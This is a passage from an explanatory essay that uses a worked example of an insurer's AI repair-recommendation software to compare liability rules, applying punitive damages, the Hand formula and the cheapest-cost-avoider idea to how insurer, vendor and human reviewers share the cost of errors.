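| None | 180 | 30 | $30,000 |
| The insurer finds and repays everyone harmed | 180 | 192 | $300,000 |
| The vendor pays the refunds | 180 | 30 | $0 |
| Managers penalize overrides | 240 | 30 | $15,000 |
| Reports become confidential and easy | 180 | 126 | $30,000 |

Careful checking pays for itself only under the policy of repaying everyone harmed, because only then does it save more than $76,000. The insurer would not have to find all of those people, since careful checking saves money overall once it has repaid slightly more than a quarter of them. Looking for them also gives a more accurate picture of the software to managers, who learn of errors that reviewers missed.

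The insurer has no financial reason to volunteer for this. Even with careful checking, it would pay $60,000 in refunds and $76,000 in extra wages, compared with $36,000 in refunds now. A regulator, a court or a contract would have to require it.

A court could create the same incentive without anyone having to find the other people harmed, by awarding more to those who complain. *Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) argues that, to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award extra damages only if the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. The standard formula, according to *Deterrence and Damages*, divides the harm by the probability of punishment. With one complaint for every ten people harmed, the insurer would owe each complainant $20,000, or $360,000 in all, and careful checking would save it money. But the 162 people who did not complain would still get nothing,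 and managers would still know of only 30 errors.

Making the vendor pay the refunds removes the insurer's reason to check. At present, quick checking costs $24,000 in wages and saves the insurer $24,000 in refunds, so it breaks even. Once the vendor pays, the insurer could save the wages by dropping the reviewers, and all 300 errors would get through, costing policyholders $600,000. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) reach the same conclusion with a model of companies that use AI agents, in which spending on checking falls to the minimum as the companies' liability for unchecked failures approaches zero.

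The vendor would have only a weak reason to improve the software, because it would pay for just a tenth of the damage. It might also recover that money by raising its prices. In one version of the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a provider that becomes liable for accidents charges its business customers more, and nobody's investment in safety changes.

Managers who see 120 overrides a month but know of only 30 errors might wrongly conclude that the software is right in most of the cases reviewers override, and penalize overrides. If they do, reviewers let doubtful recommendations pass. They then catch 60 errors, and policyholders lose $480,000, a third more than before.

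The managers do not notice, because 24 complaints and 6 reports again add up to 30 errors. In this example the total stays at 30 however well the reviewers check, because complaints and reports each bring in one error in ten. If reviewers also stop reporting errors, because a report draws attention to an override, the total falls to 24 and the software appears to have improved. The penalty also halves the value of careful checking, because extra time does little for reviewers who are afraid to reject the errors they find.

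Easier reporting doesn't change the insurer's finances, so an insurer that counts only refunds still declines to check carefully. But managers now know of 126 errors, a rate of about 1.3%. That is above the break-even rate, so a manager who counts policyholders' losses would approve careful checking.

Reports can also reduce errors without extra checking. Suppose they show that 100 of the 300 errors concern flat roofs, and the vendor fixes that fault. The same reviewers would then let 120 errors through instead of 180, saving policyholders $120,000 a month.

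Reviewers cannot report the errors they miss, but the insurer can estimate how many there are by rechecking a sample of approved recommendations. Rechecking 500 of them for 12 minutes each would cost $5,000 and should find about eight errors. If the software's true error rate were only 0.3%, the recheck would find about one.

### The Hand formula and the cheapest cost avoider

American judges often describe the duty to take precautions with a formula from a dispute over a sunken barge. In January 1944 a tug's crew retied the ropes that held the barge *Anna C* to a pier in New York Harbor. The ropes gave way and the barge drifted into a tanker, whose propeller punctured the barge. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore the evening before, so nobody noticed the leak and it sank.

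The judge, Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, wrote that a barge owner's duty depends on the probability *P* that the barge will break away, the gravity *L* of the resulting injury, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. The owner is liable for leaving out a precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*.

He concluded that the company should have had somebody aboard during working hours in daylight.

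Where a precaution only reduces a risk, *P* is the amount by which it lowers the probability. Checking one recommendation carefully costs the insurer an extra $7.60 and lowers the chance of an uncaught error from 1.8% to 0.3%. An uncaught error costs $2,000, so the check prevents an expected loss of $30, and by this test the insurer should do it. With the managers' figure for the error rate, the check prevents an expected loss of only $3, and skipping it looks reasonable. A court could correct the managers if a policyholder sued and proved the true rate, but few people would hire a lawyer over $2,000.

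A court can use the Hand formula to judge whether a precaution was worth taking, but not to decide which of several parties should bear the loss. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) argues that, as far as economic efficiency goes, the party that can avoid accidents most cheaply should bear their cost. Lawyers call this party the "cheapest cost avoider". Bearing the cost gives it a reason to compare the cost of precautions with the cost of accidents, so a court doesn't have to.

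At the insurer, most of the loss falls on the people least able to prevent it, since policyholders never see the recommendation and reviewers cannot hire more reviewers. That leaves the insurer and the vendor as the parties who could pay instead. The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations* (2024) argues against holding the vendor liable in a similar situation. If a broker uses a generic AI model and breaks securities law, it argues, the broker was probably better placed than the model's developer to prevent the violation.

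### When the insurer and the vendor can both reduce errors

The principle is harder to apply when each party controls part of the risk. Suppose the vendor could cut the software's errors from 300 a month to 150 by spending $20,000 a month on testing. Suppose also that either the insurer or the vendor now has to repay everyone harmed. Reviewers still catch 40% of errors with quick checking and 90% with careful checking.

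| Who takes the extra precaution | Damage | Cost of the precaution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $360,000 | $0 | $360,000 |
| Vendor only | $180,000 | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Insurer only | $60,000 | $76,000 | $136,000 |
| Both | $30,000 | $96,000 | $126,000 |

The total cost is lower if the insurer pays for all the damage ($136,000) than if the vendor does (at least $200,000), even though the vendor looks like the cheapest cost avoider. The vendor's testing costs $222 for each uncaught error it prevents, while careful checking by the insurer costs $507. But if the vendor has to pay for all the damage, it will test and the insurer will not check carefully. Charging the insurer leads to a lower total even though the vendor then has no reason to test.

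Splitting the refunds equally does not give both the vendor and the insurer enough reason to act either. If the insurer checks carefully, the vendor's testing prevents only $30,000 of damage, and the vendor's half of that, $15,000, is less than the $20,000 the testing costs. If the vendor tests, careful checking prevents $150,000 of damage, and the insurer's half, $75,000, is less than the $76,000 in wages. No other split works, because the insurer would need to bear more than half of the damage and the vendor more than two-thirds.

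De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, find a similar conflict in a more general model. A professional uses an AI system that sometimes gives false information, and cannot see how much its developer has invested in accuracy. If the professional is liable for the harm, she checks the system exactly as much as she should, but the developer invests nothing in accuracy. If the developer is liable, it invests, but the professional usually checks too much or too little. Sharing liability gives some of both benefits.

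Another rule in the model makes the developer liable only if the professional has checked the AI's output. Under this rule she checks too much, sometimes only to shift the liability to the developer. Once the AI is so accurate that checking is no longer worthwhile, charging the developer is the better choice in the model.

The barge case suggests another way to divide a loss. Three companies were at fault for the sinking, and Hand left the barge's owner with a third of the damage and let it recover a third from each of the other two. A rule based on fault can make each party responsible for the precaution it failed to take, whatever the others did.

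The insurer could be required to repay everyone harmed, but allowed to recover from the vendor the part of the damage that the vendor's testing would have prevented. Skipping the testing would then cost the vendor $30,000 a month, so it would spend the $20,000 on testing. The insurer could not pass on the damage caused by its own hasty checking, so it would check carefully. This arrangement requires evidence of whose failure caused which errors, and a contract that does not cap the vendor's liability below what it owes.

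Even if the insurer and the policyholders take every reasonable precaution, errors will cause $30,000 of damage a month. Traditional rules leave such a loss entirely with the victim or entirely with whoever caused it. *Sharing Residual Liability* (Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi, 2016) finds that splitting it can work better in some circumstances, for example when the parties can reduce the risk about equally well. Here the insurer seems better able to bear the loss than the policyholders, since it can spread $30,000 over thousands of premiums.

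The insurer could also get the vendor to test by paying for it. When nobody knows who the cheapest cost avoider is, Calabresi and Melamed recommend putting the loss on whoever can most easily bargain with that party. Unlike the policyholders, the insurer already has a contract with the vendor. Testing is worth $30,000 a month to an insurer that checks carefully and repays everyone, so it could offer the vendor $25,000. But it would need to measure whether errors had halved. De Chiara and colleagues find that if users can observe an AI system's accuracy, making users liable also leads the developer to invest the right amount.

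### What the example leaves out

The conclusion depends on invented rates, and real reviewers differ widely in how often they override outputs and report errors. If one in three harmed policyholders complained, careful checking would save the insurer $100,000 in refunds and pay for itself without any other change.

The example also assumes that reviewers catch the same share of errors after the software improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that people miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer. If halving the errors reduced careful reviewers' catch rate from 90% to 80%, 30 errors would still get through, as many as before the vendor's testing.

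Real reviewers also reject correct recommendations. If careful reviewers did so in 1% of the 9,700 correct cases, the insurer would send crews on 97 needless urgent visits a month, costing $48,500 at $500 each. Careful checking would still be worthwhile for the insurer and policyholders together, but it would save the insurer money only if the insurer repaid more than 41% of those harmed.

The insurer in this example gains nothing from the damage, but many insurers would gain from an error. If the software underpaid 300 claims by $2,000 each, the insurer would keep the money whenever nobody complained. Careful checking would then cost it $270,000 a month in extra payments on top of the wages. Even a duty to repay everyone would not make checking worthwhile, because the insurer would owe the same $2,000 whether it caught the error or repaid it later. Checking would save it money only if it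 also had to pay a penalty of more than $507 for each uncaught error.

The $2,000 covers repairs, but a leak can also ruin family photographs or force someone to move out for weeks. In health insurance, a wrong recommendation can delay treatment until it no longer works. Calabresi and Melamed count such losses as costs but admit that putting a dollar value on a lost leg would seem callous. An insurer can still compare how many such injuries different arrangements would prevent. Because it cannot make up for these injuries afterward, it has more reason to have someone check the recommendations that could cause them before they take effect.
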